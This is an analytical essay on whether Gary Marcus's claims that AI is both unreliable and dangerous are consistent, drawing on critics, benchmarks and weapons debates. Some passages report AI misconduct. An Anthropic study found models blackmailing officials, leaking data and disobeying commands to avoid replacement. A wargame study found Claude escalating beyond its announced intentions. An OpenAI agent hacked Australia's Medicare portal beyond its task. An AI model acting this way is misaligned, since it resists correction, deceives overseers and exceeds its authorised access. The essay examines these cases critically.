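# Can AI be both unreliable and dangerous? The charge of contradiction against Gary Marcus

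## The charge: how can AI be stupid and dangerous at once?

Gary Marcus, an American cognitive scientist and professor emeritus of psychology and neural science at New York University, is one of the best-known critics of the technology behind ChatGPT. His doubts are much older than ChatGPT. He wrote about neural networks, the kind of learning program that includes today's chatbots, in a 1992 monograph on language acquisition. He told Communications of the ACM that in 1998 he trained the simple networks then popular and pointed out several examples of what people now call distribution shift, where a network that does well on cases like those it learned from can fail on different ones. Marcus sold a machine learning company to Uber in 2016, testified before the US Senate in 2023, and comments on the industry several times a week in his newsletter, *Marcus on AI*.

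Marcus mainly criticizes large language models (LLMs), which learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next and can then answer questions, write code and run tools. LLMs hallucinate, meaning they state falsehoods as fact, and Marcus thinks this is inherent in their design. He also doubts that LLMs alone will become artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities, though he expects AGI to arrive by some other route.

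Marcus has said for years that LLMs are both stupid and dangerous. Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025) reports that at a summit in December 2025 he called LLMs useful but said "you can't really align them", meaning that nobody can get them to reliably do what people intend. In October 2026 Marcus (2026) asked in his newsletter whether generative AI would do more harm than good, and less than two weeks later he wrote that the generative AI bubble may finally have popped. Several people have wondered how he can believe all of this.

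### Who asked, and what they asked

Steven Levy raised the charge in a WIRED column of May 2023, under the headline "Gary Marcus Used to Call AI Stupid—Now He Calls It Dangerous". Levy wrote that Marcus's message "seems to court a contradiction". In September 2024 Eliza Strickland of *IEEE Spectrum*, an engineering magazine, asked Marcus whether the two views are coherent. Both journalists raised a fair question, and Marcus had an answer ready. He holds, roughly, that the danger of a system depends on the power people give it.

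The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was working on AI safety at OpenAI that year, had already pressed the point harder in *Should GPT exist?*, a blog post of February 2023. He found it consistent to say that GPT is dangerous because it works all too well. He had more trouble with people who call GPT a defective, overhyped product and also want it shut down as terrifying. He suspected them of some contempt for ordinary users, of thinking that experts know better than to trust GPT but the public will fall for it.

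A month later more than a thousand people, including Marcus, signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in scaling up models like GPT-4. In a second post, *If AI scaling is to be shut down, let it be for a coherent reason*, Aaronson put four questions to the signatories. The last was for those who had been ridiculing GPT until about a week before: "How can you have it both ways?" If GPT-4 is dangerous because it is too stupid, he argued, then GPT-5 should be safer because it will be smarter, and anyone who cares about safety should want to scale as fast as possible. But if GPT-4 is dangerous because it is too smart, he asked, why won't the sceptics admit it?

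When a reader objected that a smarter AI isn't necessarily safer, Aaronson agreed. He was only saying what follows from "dangerous because stupid", all else being equal. That qualification matters because a smarter model may also gain more users and access to more software.

Further down the same page, Aaronson named Marcus. He granted that one could conceivably hold both views, but every way of doing so looked strained to him. He asked whether people feared that GPT would talk its way into running critical infrastructure, write propaganda that sways elections, or design a supervirus, and argued that any of these would be impressive. He suspected that the "unimpressive but terrifying" camp hated what GPT's success did to their worldview and was using whatever argument might get traction. That may be true of some people, but Marcus's motives have no bearing on whether the two claims are consistent.

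Casey Newton, a technology journalist, made a different criticism of Marcus in December 2024. His Platformer essay *The phony comforts of AI skepticism* sorted critics of AI into two camps. The first holds that AI "is fake and sucks", and Newton found it mostly among outsiders who post on social networks and write newsletters. The second holds that AI "is real and dangerous" and consists mostly of people who build or study the systems. Newton described the first camp as reasoning that LLMs only predict and do not understand, that making them bigger yields diminishing returns, that these limits are permanent, and that investors will therefore probably never get their money back. This reasoning leads easily to the view that LLMs will fade as NFTs did, a view Newton associated with Marcus.

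Newton complained that such critics focus on what AI does worst while practitioners improve what it does best. In his account, the critics enjoy it when a chatbot can't count the r's in "strawberry" and take little interest in what it can do. GPT-2 had failed Marcus's arithmetic problems and GPT-3 had failed his problems in everyday reasoning, but Newton wrote that by 2023 GPT-4 got all of them right. Marcus told him that new models often learn the exact published examples and still miss slight variations. As evidence that the harm was growing, Newton quoted Amazon's chief security officer, who said that hostile attempts against the company had risen from about 100 million a day to 750 million within six or seven months. That count doesn't show how many of the attempts involved AI.

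Newton worried in his essay that people who hear AI is a bubble will relax when they shouldn't. He never argued that AI can't be both "overrated" and "dangerous", so it would be unfair to say he accused Marcus of contradiction. He conceded that Marcus doesn't "exactly" say AI is fake and sucks. He agreed with Marcus that AI needs its own regulator and that nobody can guarantee an honest or harmless system, and he ended by granting that both camps think AI could go really badly.

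Newton's two camps leave no room for the many people who think AI is both overrated and dangerous. Marcus protested the next day. A reply on the technology blog Disconnect, *Dismissing critics has "real and dangerous" consequences*, argued that AI "can both suck and be dangerous". Dave Karpf, an academic who counts himself among the sceptics, went further in *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*. He wrote that sceptics consider generative AI very real, and very dangerous specifically because it doesn't work as advertised.

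### Did Marcus change his mind?

Marcus had denied changing his mind several weeks before Levy's column came out, though anyone who read only its headline, with its "used to" and "now", would think he had. In late March 2023 he publicly amplified the worries of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, which surprised people enough that they started a Twitter thread to guess at what he now believed. Marcus answered them in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*: "My beliefs have not in fact changed." He still thought that LLMs had little to do with AGI. He repeated the point in *The Open Letter Controversy*, after the letter came out, writing that LLMs were still unreliable and a poor basis for factuality but could nonetheless "rip apart our social fabric".

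Near the top of the post in which he denies any change, Marcus writes that Hinton "has started to worry, and so have I", which is a change of some kind. He explains in the rest of the post that his estimate of the models' intelligence had stayed the same, but he had become more alarmed because a great many people now used them and companies were connecting them to other software.

Levy's headline was therefore about half right. The alarm was fairly new, but Marcus had never stopped calling AI stupid. At the end of 2024, in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, he still described LLMs as "wildly overrated" and, in the next point of the same list, as "already dangerous, despite their limits". If anything, this makes his position harder to defend, because he has to explain how the two views fit together, which he wouldn't have to do if he had given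 up one for the other.

### The premise that the contradiction needs

As they stand, "AI is unreliable" and "AI is dangerous" do not conflict. One is about how often a system gets things right and the other is about harm. To make them collide, a critic has to argue something like this:

1. LLMs are dangerous.
2. Only a highly capable system can be dangerous.
3. So LLMs are highly capable.
4. But LLMs are stupid, and a stupid system is not highly capable.

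The second line is the capability premise, and the conclusion doesn't follow without it. Levy and Newton don't state it. Aaronson comes closest when he says that he can't separate the reasons for fearing GPT from the reasons for being impressed by it.

The premise is easily confused with the milder claim that danger grows with capability. Newton seems to have the milder claim in mind when he writes that the systems are more helpful than ever and also do more harm than ever. That claim may well be true, but it doesn't create a contradiction. It implies only that a mediocre system is less dangerous than a brilliant one, and a smaller danger spread over hundreds of millions of users can still add up to a great deal of harm.

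How plausible the premise is also depends on what "dangerous" means. The dangers Marcus lists are things like propaganda, deepfakes and discrimination in hiring and housing. He isn't predicting that today's LLMs will wipe out humanity, which most people would doubt without first hearing about some remarkable abilities. *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus* (Jammot, 2023) quotes him as "not personally that concerned about extinction risk, at least for now".

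That leaves the word "stupid" in the fourth line, which people use of AI in at least three senses.

"Stupid" can mean low peak capability, where peak capability is the hardest thing a system can do when it succeeds. In this sense, the premise has some merit. A model that can't design a supervirus even at its best can't give one to anybody, so Aaronson is right about that example. His propaganda example is weaker. Swaying an election might be an impressive result, but what the propagandist needs from the model is fluent prose in bulk, which GPT-4 could already supply. Marcus doesn't deny that some minimum ability is necessary. In *GPT-5 and irrational exuberance*, an essay from the spring of 2023, he calls GPT "just smart enough to be dangerous". Much of the dispute between the two men is about how high that minimum is, and it surely differs from harm to harm.

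"Stupid" can also mean unreliable, in the sense that the system gets things wrong too often, including easy things. Newton calls this the floor and peak capability the ceiling. The argument fails for this meaning because a system can have a low floor and a high ceiling. A model that solves a very hard problem and then botches a simple one is both highly capable and unreliable, so the fourth line is false of it. An unreliable system can also hurt people. Karpf gives the example of ShotSpotter, a system of acoustic sensors that was supposed to tell police where someone had fired a gun. By his account, its error rates were always too high, but police departments spent millions on it anyway, and officers harassed a lot of Black people and tried to put some of them in jail. He writes that if ShotSpotter had failed only in the laboratory, the failure would have been a problem for the company and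 its investors.

A reader who replied to Aaronson under the name Damian offered a simpler version of the argument. A man says he is building a gun and points a pillow on a stick at you. You tell him it's a bad gun. He comes back with fireworks strapped to the stick, and later with a thousand fireworks. It is still a bad gun, but it is now dangerous enough that you should leave the room. Damian himself thought GPT-4 was very impressive, but he didn't think anyone had to agree with him about that to be afraid of it.

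The last sense is lack of understanding. Marcus and others say that an LLM handles words without grasping what they refer to. Even if they are right, a forged message that empties someone's bank account does the same damage whether or not the program that wrote it understood money. A reader commenting on Marcus's post about the open letter brought up the Morris worm, a program that spread across the early internet in 1988 and left angry administrators with many machines to repair. The reader called it second-rate code, and nobody would say it understood anything. A defender of the premise could reply that a system needs understanding to plan, adapt and get around people who try to stop it. That is reasonable, but it is a point about what the system can do at its best, which is the peak capability discussed earlier.

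Marcus himself doesn't separate claims about understanding, reliability and peak capability. In the same 2023 essay, he describes how Bing's chatbot accused a lawyer of sexual harassment after misreading an op-ed that reported the opposite. He writes that GPT is "too dumb to comprehend an op-ed", which is a claim about understanding, and that it spreads falsehoods it fails to verify, which is a claim about reliability. He also makes two claims about peak capability, that GPT-4 plays chess about as well as the computers of 1978 and that GPTs on their own do not do scientific discovery.

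Marcus's claims about peak capability have held up worst. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell lists more recent achievements of large AI systems, including gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and help in solving long-standing problems in mathematics and biology. Marcus can point out that some of the systems behind such results combine an LLM with other methods, as he has long recommended, but a critic may fairly say that he set the ceiling too low. That criticism does little to support the charge of contradiction, however, because low peak capability was the one kind of stupidity that was hard to reconcile with being dangerous.

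## Marcus's reply: power, misuse and misplaced trust

Marcus had published his answer before either journalist asked for it, in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, the March 2023 post in which he denied changing his mind. He objected that much of the writing on AI risk treats it as the risk of superintelligent machines escaping human control. In the near term he was more worried about "MAI risk", the risk from mediocre AI that is unreliable but widely used and has a lot of access to the world.

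Plenty of people of ordinary intelligence have caused serious trouble, so Marcus thought that "in many ways, the critical variable is not intelligence but power", and that power often comes down to access. In principle, a single idiot with the nuclear codes could destroy the world. LLMs had posed little problem while they were a laboratory curiosity, but by 2023 criminals had heard of them, and the start-up Adept had just raised $350 million to let LLMs operate almost any program.

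He made the same point to Levy that May, saying that "there's a difference between power and intelligence" and that people were suddenly giving LLMs a lot of power. He still described the danger this way two years later. LSE's *The future of AI* (2025), the announcement of a talk he gave in London, lists corporate irresponsibility, widespread adoption, a lack of regulation and a huge number of unknowns, but not how intelligent the models are.

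If the danger lies in access to the models, the obvious remedy is to limit it, and Marcus told Levy that he would rather pause the deployment of new models than their training. That is a fair answer to Aaronson's argument that people who fear a stupid GPT should want a smarter one. But it makes Marcus's signature on the open letter look odd, since the letter asked for a pause in training. He admitted to Levy that he didn't expect the pause to make much difference and had signed mostly to align himself with other critics of AI.

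The nuclear codes example shows that power without much intelligence can be enough for a disaster, but it doesn't show that anyone will give that power to an unreliable machine. The idiot is dangerous only because somebody built missiles that work and then let him have the codes, and governments try hard to keep the codes away from people like him.

Power and intelligence are also harder to separate than Marcus's line to Levy suggests. In his own post, he cites OpenAI's observation that an LLM could trick a person into solving a Captcha, the puzzle that websites use to keep bots out. In that case, the model gained access by being a little clever. Companies also connect models to their software partly because the models seem able to use it. But Marcus can answer the charge without fully separating the two, as long as a system can become much more dangerous without becoming much smarter.

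### Because it is stupid, or although it is stupid?

Marcus went further in 2024, telling Strickland that "some of the danger actually stems from its stupidity". Readers can easily miss the word "some", which limits his claim to part of the danger. His examples include misuse, accidents and a general inability to predict what these systems will do, and stupidity has a different role in each.

Unreliability matters least in misuse. In *Hoping for the Best as AI Evolves* (2022), Marcus wrote that for states and others who deliberately produce propaganda, hallucinations are "not an obstacle, but a virtue". He had in mind what a 2016 RAND report called Russia's firehose of propaganda, which relies on volume and tries to leave people unsure what they can trust. Inconsistent output does not harm such a campaign. He was at least as worried about cost. Russian troll farms had spent more than $1 million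 a month during the 2016 election, and by the end of 2022 a propagandist could own a custom-trained LLM for less than $500,000.

"Virtue" seems too strong to me as a description of what the propagandist gets, even on Marcus's own account.

A propagandist can tolerate a model that gets facts wrong, and he benefits from one that will write any falsehood on request. Random errors are of little use to him, though, and they get in his way if he wants the same lie repeated ten thousand times. Fraud is a clearer case because it relies on sounding authentic, which the models do well. The Europol report that Marcus quotes in the MAI post warns that LLMs let criminals write phishing messages, which trick people into giving up passwords or money, faster and "much more authentically". The danger from misuse therefore exists mostly despite AI being dumb.

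When the harm is accidental, Marcus can properly say that AI is dangerous because it is unreliable. In the 2022 essay, he warns that a model asked why crushed porcelain is good in breast milk may answer that it helps balance the nutrients. A parent who believed this could badly hurt a baby. Marcus also describes how Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, temporarily banned answers written by ChatGPT because too few were correct.

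People will misplace their trust in an unreliable system only if its answers sound right and it is right often enough that they stop checking. Nobody would take medical advice from a program that printed gibberish. In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (2026), Marcus calls LLMs "often spectacularly correct" and, at other times, unpredictably and bafflingly wrong. People are more likely to trust a system like that too much than one that always fails.

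The remaining danger is that nobody, including the developers, can guarantee how an LLM will behave. Marcus wrote in 2023 that "the real issue is control", and in June 2025 he cited experiments that supported this in *LLMs* (2025). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had tested models from several developers and found that some blackmailed officials or leaked sensitive information to competitors when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. The models often disobeyed direct commands. Anthropic noted that it had not yet seen this in real deployments, and Marcus repeated the "yet" in a paragraph of its own. He doesn't think an LLM wants to hurt anyone, but it can give instructions that would be deadly if somebody followed them.

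Marcus puts some of this down to stupidity, writing that Claude doesn't really understand its instructions and can't keep to them. Higdon (2026) goes further in *The Danger Isn't That AI Is Too Smart — It's That It's Stupid*, claiming that recent reports of AI systems "breaking loose" show that AI isn't intelligent enough to follow basic instructions. But a system can disobey an instruction it understands, and finding a way to blackmail someone takes some ability. The ignorance that matters most here is people's ignorance of what the system will do, so it isn't quite right to say that AI is dangerous either because it is stupid or although it is. A smarter system could be just as hard to predict, and Marcus himself expects that future technology may be harder to control.

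### The reply to Newton

When Newton published his essay in December 2024, Marcus accused him of falling into "a familiar trap" by assuming that a stupid or overrated AI can't be dangerous. Marcus argued that people can use a stupid AI that is blind to facts to make propaganda or deepfakes, and that they can also use an AI known to hallucinate to target weapons. He thought the second might happen soon because OpenAI had just announced a collaboration with the defence company Anduril. The two examples support rather different claims about how a stupid AI can be dangerous, because the AI does what the propagandist wants but fails the army.

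Marcus then said a person could hold three beliefs together: that scaling up LLMs won't simply produce AGI, that the business model is doubtful, and that the tools are already powerful but unreliable and untrustworthy, and therefore dangerous. He is right that these don't contradict one another, because the harms he lists come from the LLMs people already have, and doubts about scaling are about what LLMs will become.

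In the same post, Marcus wrote that even a 5% chance that he was wrong about diminishing returns would be a reason to prepare for AGI immediately, because global treaties tend to take a decade. A few days later, in *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out*, he added that by diminishing returns he had always meant smaller gains, not an end to improvement.

The word "powerful" in his list is ambiguous, though. In 2023 he described power as something people gave to the models, but here he attributes it to the tools themselves. If Marcus means that the tools can do many difficult things, he has conceded much of Newton's point. If he means that they reach many people and a lot of software, the danger depends on companies continuing to deploy tools whose business model he doubts.

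### Would a commercial dud still be dangerous?

Marcus had raised those doubts in *What If Generative AI Turned Out to be a Dud?* in August 2023. Investors were valuing AI companies as if they expected trillion-dollar markets, but the industry's revenues were rumoured to be in the hundreds of millions. Most of the money seemed to come from writing text and code, and programmers are trained to catch the errors in code. Marcus thought other customers might become discouraged. A judge had already harshly criticised one lawyer for relying on ChatGPT for legal research. If nobody can fix hallucinations, he argued, generative AI probably won't make a trillion dollars a year, and if it doesn't, it probably won't have the impact people expect.

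This gives critics a better objection than the charge of contradiction. On Marcus's account, mediocre AI is dangerous when it is widely deployed. But if it is mediocre, customers should notice, stop paying and disconnect it, and the danger should shrink without regulation. He also doubted the technology's impact in August after warning in the spring that it could tear society apart, which is a little awkward.

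Part of the answer is that the essay forecasts poor returns for investors, not that people will stop using the tools. Marcus expected programmers, marketers and students to keep using them. A product can lose money and still have hundreds of millions of users, and low prices can cause both. Marcus predicted that price wars would eat up the profits because every company was following much the same recipe. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026), he says this happened. The low prices that hurt OpenAI's investors also make the models more affordable for scammers.

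A company also cannot always take back what it has released. Meta withdrew Galactica, an LLM, three days after launching it in November 2022, following reports that it could produce political and scientific misinformation. But Meta had already made the model open source and published a paper on how it worked, so anyone with the right skills could copy it.

The market is also better at correcting errors that hurt the buyer than errors that hurt somebody else. A lawyer who gets into trouble with a judge will be more careful next time. But one of the harms Marcus mentions in his reply to Newton is insurers using AI to deny claims, where a mistake costs the claimant money and may save the insurer some. Lawsuits or regulation could change that, but in 2025 Marcus thought it almost certain that the US would not hold AI companies responsible for major harms soon.

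Commercial failure could create new dangers. In The Star's *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down* (2025), an interview by the news agency AFP, Marcus predicted that investors who wanted their money back would push AI companies towards surveillance. The companies hold a lot of private data, he said, and could sell it as a "consolation prize". The dud essay adds that AI could do harm even if it doesn't work at all. Governments that expect it to transform the world may put off protecting consumers for fear of slowing the industry, and may let tensions with China grow, possibly even into a war in Taiwan, "over a mirage".

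These answers work best for misuse, where the person using the model has no reason to give it up. They are weaker for accidents, because firms sometimes notice that a tool isn't working. Marcus talks about a "Klarna effect", in which companies rehire people after making extravagant claims about AI. He reasonably takes this as a sign that generative AI isn't as good as its promoters said, but the rehiring is also the correction that the objection predicts. In reply, he has to argue that the correction comes late, after firms have deployed the system and people have relied on it.

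Some evidence suggests that AI is being adopted before it is properly tested. Art Keller, who shared Marcus's June 2025 post with his own readers, added that friends working on sensitive matters for the US Department of Defense had told him of a push "at every level" to build AI into its processes before any careful evaluation. This account is second-hand, but it fits the pattern on which Marcus's argument depends. On whether spending on AI pays off, Marcus (2026) headlined an October post with a new study's conclusion that measurable financial effects remain very difficult to find.

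But the customers did not leave. Revenue has grown from hundreds of millions of dollars in 2023 to tens of billions a year, and Marcus admits that the high valuations lasted much longer than he expected. He could say that this proves his point about deployment, since the market has not taken unreliable AI out of use. A simpler explanation for much of the growth is that the models got better and people found them useful. To that extent, adoption hasn't outpaced the evidence, and the danger comes less from mediocrity than he suggests. Marcus accepts that there is a case that things are improving, but doubts that they are improving fast enough to justify the trillions invested.

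The fall in AI stocks in the autumn of 2026 doesn't settle this. Marcus noted that the chipmaker Nvidia had lost 29% of its value in six months, but a fall in its share price doesn't stop people from using chatbots.

### His position in late 2026

Marcus's September 2026 call for a boycott rests on much the same argument as the MAI post. He wrote that the trouble with current machines is that they are too unreliable to trust, not that they are "too smart", and that people are rapidly giving them too much power. He wanted companies to pause building such systems, or at least deploying them, and to stop giving them access to the internet. He put the chance of doom low and the chance of dystopia high. The next day, in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he complained that a constant focus on end-of-the-world fantasies had made the situation worse.

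*Will Generative AI do more harm than good?* (October 2026) compared the technology's harms with its benefits. Marcus listed among the harms deepfake pornography, phishing, disinformation, surveillance, governments' subtle influence on LLMs, the taking of artists' and writers' work, and "cognitive surrender", or people letting the machine do their thinking. He also included a wave of hacks that some people were calling "Black October", but wrote that the effects on employment had been milder than some expected. He had friends who got a lot out of generative AI, mainly for coding, but he cited the economist Torsten Slok's case that many of the promised benefits weren't appearing. Marcus concluded that it was "not hard to make the argument" that the technology had so far been a net detriment to society.

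Weighing AI's benefits against its harms suggests how it could be both unreliable and dangerous. An honest business often needs correct answers, while a spammer can send a million messages and profit from the few that work. If so, unreliability reduces the benefits more than the harms, and a disappointing product can still leave society worse off.

But most of the harms in the ledger are misuse, and several depend on the models working well. A phishing message has to convince its reader, and a hack has to get past the target's defences. Marcus's September explanation, that the machines are too unreliable, fits cognitive surrender much better than it fits Black October.

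## When unreliability adds to danger and when it reduces it

Blaming AI's danger on its unreliability makes sense only if AI is still unreliable, which is less obvious in late 2026 than it was in 2023. There is good recent evidence that the best models still get easy things wrong, even though AI has now contributed to computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

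### How reliable are the best models?

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in groups of four close variants, to check whether a model that gets one right also gets the others right.

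On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. When they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants, their average fell to 86%. The same models could solve every group of questions in four tries, so they were able to do the tasks but didn't do them every time.

The fall from about 97% to 86% sounds worse than it is, because a system that is right 97% of the time, with its mistakes scattered at random, would get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time. The test also makes the models look worse than they would on ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries and a failure would look absurd. That is a sensible way to find weak spots, but it doesn't produce a fair sample of what people ask. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong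 answers, and a model that misreads a neon sign may still read a contract well.

The weaker models did much worse. The gap between what a model could do at least once and what it did every time was under 8 percentage points for the most consistent model and 80 for the least. Someone who has read about the best model may well be using a weaker one.

It is also hard to predict which answers will be wrong. A person who is good at one task is usually good at similar ones, but Melanie Mitchell pointed out in The Yale Review that this isn't true of AI. She described how several models did dramatically worse on simple arithmetic problems when researchers at Apple added irrelevant details, such as that five of the kiwis somebody had picked were a bit smaller than average. Newer models may not make this mistake, but users still can't safely assume that a model that has handled a hundred cases well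 will handle the next one, although most people would assume it of a colleague.

Marcus is right that AI is still unreliable, but it is much more reliable than when he first made the argument. Whether the improvement makes people safer depends on the kind of harm.

### Why better accuracy can cause more accidents

Suppose an insurer lets an AI system decide 1,000 claims without anyone checking them, and it gets 10% wrong, or 100 claims. The developer then reduces the error rate to 1%, so the insurer lets the system decide 100,000 claims. It now makes 1,000 errors, ten times as many as before, even though its error rate is a tenth of what it was.

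These numbers are invented, but the relationship is general. The number of errors is the number of unchecked decisions multiplied by the error rate, so better accuracy reduces accidents only if people don't expand their use of the system even faster. Aaronson's argument for wanting a smarter GPT works only if people keep using it about as much as before, but accuracy is one of the main reasons they give a system more to do. They may also give it more important tasks, where each error would do more harm.

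The calculation leaves out the errors made by whoever decided the claims before. Human clerks who got 3% of those 100,000 claims wrong would have made 3,000 errors, so the insurer's customers would be better off with the machine. AI can cause more accidents even as the total number of accidents falls. Marcus's argument is strongest where the machine replaces somebody more careful, or where it makes decisions that nobody would otherwise have made.

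Accidents are probably most common when a system is reliable enough that people stop checking it but still wrong fairly often. That level of reliability surely differs from task to task, and for most tasks nobody knows whether today's models have passed it.

### When errors protect people

Unreliability can also make people safer. Suppose someone uses an AI system for a harmful task with 20 steps, all of which must succeed. If the system gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes the task about 12% of the time (0.9 to the 20th power). If it gets each step right 99% of the time, that rises to about 82%. For harms like this one, Marcus's critics are right that unreliability makes AI less dangerous.

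But the criminal may be able to try again, as when a scammer sends another message after the first one fails. Ten independent attempts with a 12% chance each give about a 73% chance that at least one succeeds. Unreliability therefore protects people mainly when a failed attempt makes it harder to try again, for example by alerting the police or using up something that is hard to replace.

A system that detects its own mistakes can overcome its unreliability more easily. If it can retry each failed step once, with the same 90% chance of success, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the chance of completing a 20-step task rises to 82%.

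The attempts might not be independent, though. A system that doesn't know how to do the ninth step will fail there every time, so ten attempts will be no better than one. This is low peak capability rather than unreliability, and it protects people much better, as in Aaronson's supervirus example. If a model can do the task occasionally, a patient user may succeed just by retrying.

### Weapons

In February 2026, the reliability of AI became the subject of a public contract dispute. Anthropic was the first AI company the US military cleared for classified work, but it did not allow the military to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that attack without human oversight. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that it drop these limits. WBUR's *Why the Pentagon wants AI without guardrails* describes how Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused and Hegseth then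 ordered the Pentagon to designate the company a supply chain risk. A day later, the military reportedly used Claude in its attack on Iran.

Amodei said that today's AI is "nowhere near reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons, because nobody has solved its basic unpredictability. He stood to lose military business by saying so, which makes his statement more persuasive than the same words from a critic. He also worried about who would oversee a large army of drones if no human soldiers were deciding whom to shoot. This second worry has little to do with errors, because in the wrong hands, drones that always hit their targets would be at least as frightening as drones that sometimes missed. More reliable AI would also make mass surveillance more effective.

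Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said that nobody should consider any current LLM for a fully lethal autonomous weapon system, and that it was "ludicrous even to suggest it". Marcus reprinted the comment in *Retired US Air Force General Jack Shanahan on the Anthropic-Pentagon tensions*.

In *Code Red for Humanity?*, written as the dispute neared a crisis, Marcus (2026) warned that using unreliable generative AI in weapons without humans in the loop could be catastrophic. Adapting a slogan from a button he wore as a teenager, he wrote that "one hallucination could ruin your whole planet."

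Weapons are probably the best example of AI being dangerous because it is unreliable. The army wants the weapon to hit the right target, but a mistake can kill the wrong person, and trying again can't undo that. The example also fits the calculation about accidents, because being the better product helped get Claude into the war. Steven Levy, the journalist who had put the charge of contradiction to Marcus three years earlier, told WBUR that people in the military preferred Claude to the model from Elon Musk's xAI because they found it more reliable. However, a hallucination could ruin the planet only if somebody connected an LLM to weapons powerful enough to do that, and the dispute was not about nuclear weapons.

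Anthropic's limit allows AI in weapons if a human oversees it. In *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, argues that this isn't enough. She wants a ban on generative AI in the control of any weapon until researchers can predict when it will hallucinate, and she doesn't think it is ready even as an assistive tool. Human operators who receive a lot of false information under time pressure become overwhelmed, she writes, and then tend to follow the machine's recommendation without question. A machine that is rarely wrong can also weaken human oversight, because it gives operators no reason to stay alert.

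Much of Cummings's evidence is old or indirect. The hallucination rates she cites come largely from GPT-4 and other models that companies have since replaced. There is no public data on generative AI in weapons, so she relies on data from self-driving cars, which mostly use other kinds of AI. Cars that braked for objects that weren't there have caused about twice as many crashes as cars that missed real ones. Outsiders also can't compare an AI weapon's mistakes with those of soldiers, who misidentify targets too. But her test is whether anyone can predict the errors, and a lower error rate alone doesn't meet it. She admits that such systems are hard to improve without real-world use, and proposes special test ranges and a national research programme on hallucinations.

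### Do models escalate by mistake?

In the same post, Marcus wrote that data now supported his warning. He meant Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), in which three LLMs played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Marcus reported that multiple models had chosen the nuclear option in 95% of cases.

Payne, of King's College London, used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted what its opponent would do, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. Their options ranged from complete surrender through diplomacy and conventional fighting to all-out nuclear war.

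In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, and 76% escalated to threats of a strategic nuclear strike. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. All-out nuclear war happened only three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose something less extreme, and a rule Payne wrote to imitate accidents in war raised that choice to all-out nuclear war.

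These results are alarming, but very little in them looks like hallucination. The models gave coherent reasons for escalating and often predicted their opponents well. Claude's play looks ruthless rather than incompetent. It was usually honest about its intentions when the stakes were low but often went further than it had announced near the nuclear threshold, and it won all six of its games without a deadline against other models.

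The game's design partly explains the escalation. Whichever side escalated further gained territory, and a side with enough territory won. In some scenarios, the aggressor was told that the opportunity might not come again. A model that escalated may therefore have been playing well by the rules, and we can't tell from its willingness to use nuclear weapons in a game what it would advise a real president. Because the study included only 21 games, Payne doesn't claim statistical confidence for all his findings.

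The models did make errors, however, some of them serious. In games with a deadline, Claude and Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would stay restrained because it had been restrained so far. Gemini predicted this even after writing that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding preparations for a real strike. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one, so anyone who had tested it only without a deadline would have thought it was safe.

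Other research suggests that the models' choices are unstable. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) reports that, in earlier work, rewording a crisis scenario or running it again changed what models decided. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese. A settled disposition to escalate shouldn't depend on the language used.

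Most plausibly, the models tend to escalate in games like this one, and the strength of that tendency varies with details that shouldn't matter. That supports Marcus's claim that nobody should trust them with such decisions. It gives less support to his emphasis on hallucination, because a model that never got a fact wrong might still escalate just as readily. The two problems can also make each other worse. The accidents in Payne's game moved a choice up by only one to three steps, but this was enough to cause all-out war because GPT-5.2 had already climbed so high.

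Payne writes that no one proposes letting LLMs make nuclear decisions. He is more concerned about their role in choosing targets and assessing how a conflict might escalate.

### The Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent had been asked to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that it first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency, then hacked the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. The agent lacked the safeguards that OpenAI's public models usually have.

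The damage seems to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or personal information, and SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that, at that stage, nobody believed it had accessed any. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and said that its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation.

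The agent was unreliable in one important sense, because it was bad at knowing that it shouldn't hack. Its developers wanted research on medical spending, and a reliable researcher doesn't break into a government website to get it. But the agent did harm only because it was also good at hacking. A less skilful agent would have failed at the second website, just as this one had failed at the first. So it would be misleading to call the breach an example of AI being dangerous because it is stupid.

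The breach also shows that one failed attempt offers little protection when an agent can easily try elsewhere, and that rare errors add up at scale. OpenAI found the incident during a review that covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". If an agent did something like this in only one run in a million, a billion runs would still produce a thousand incidents.

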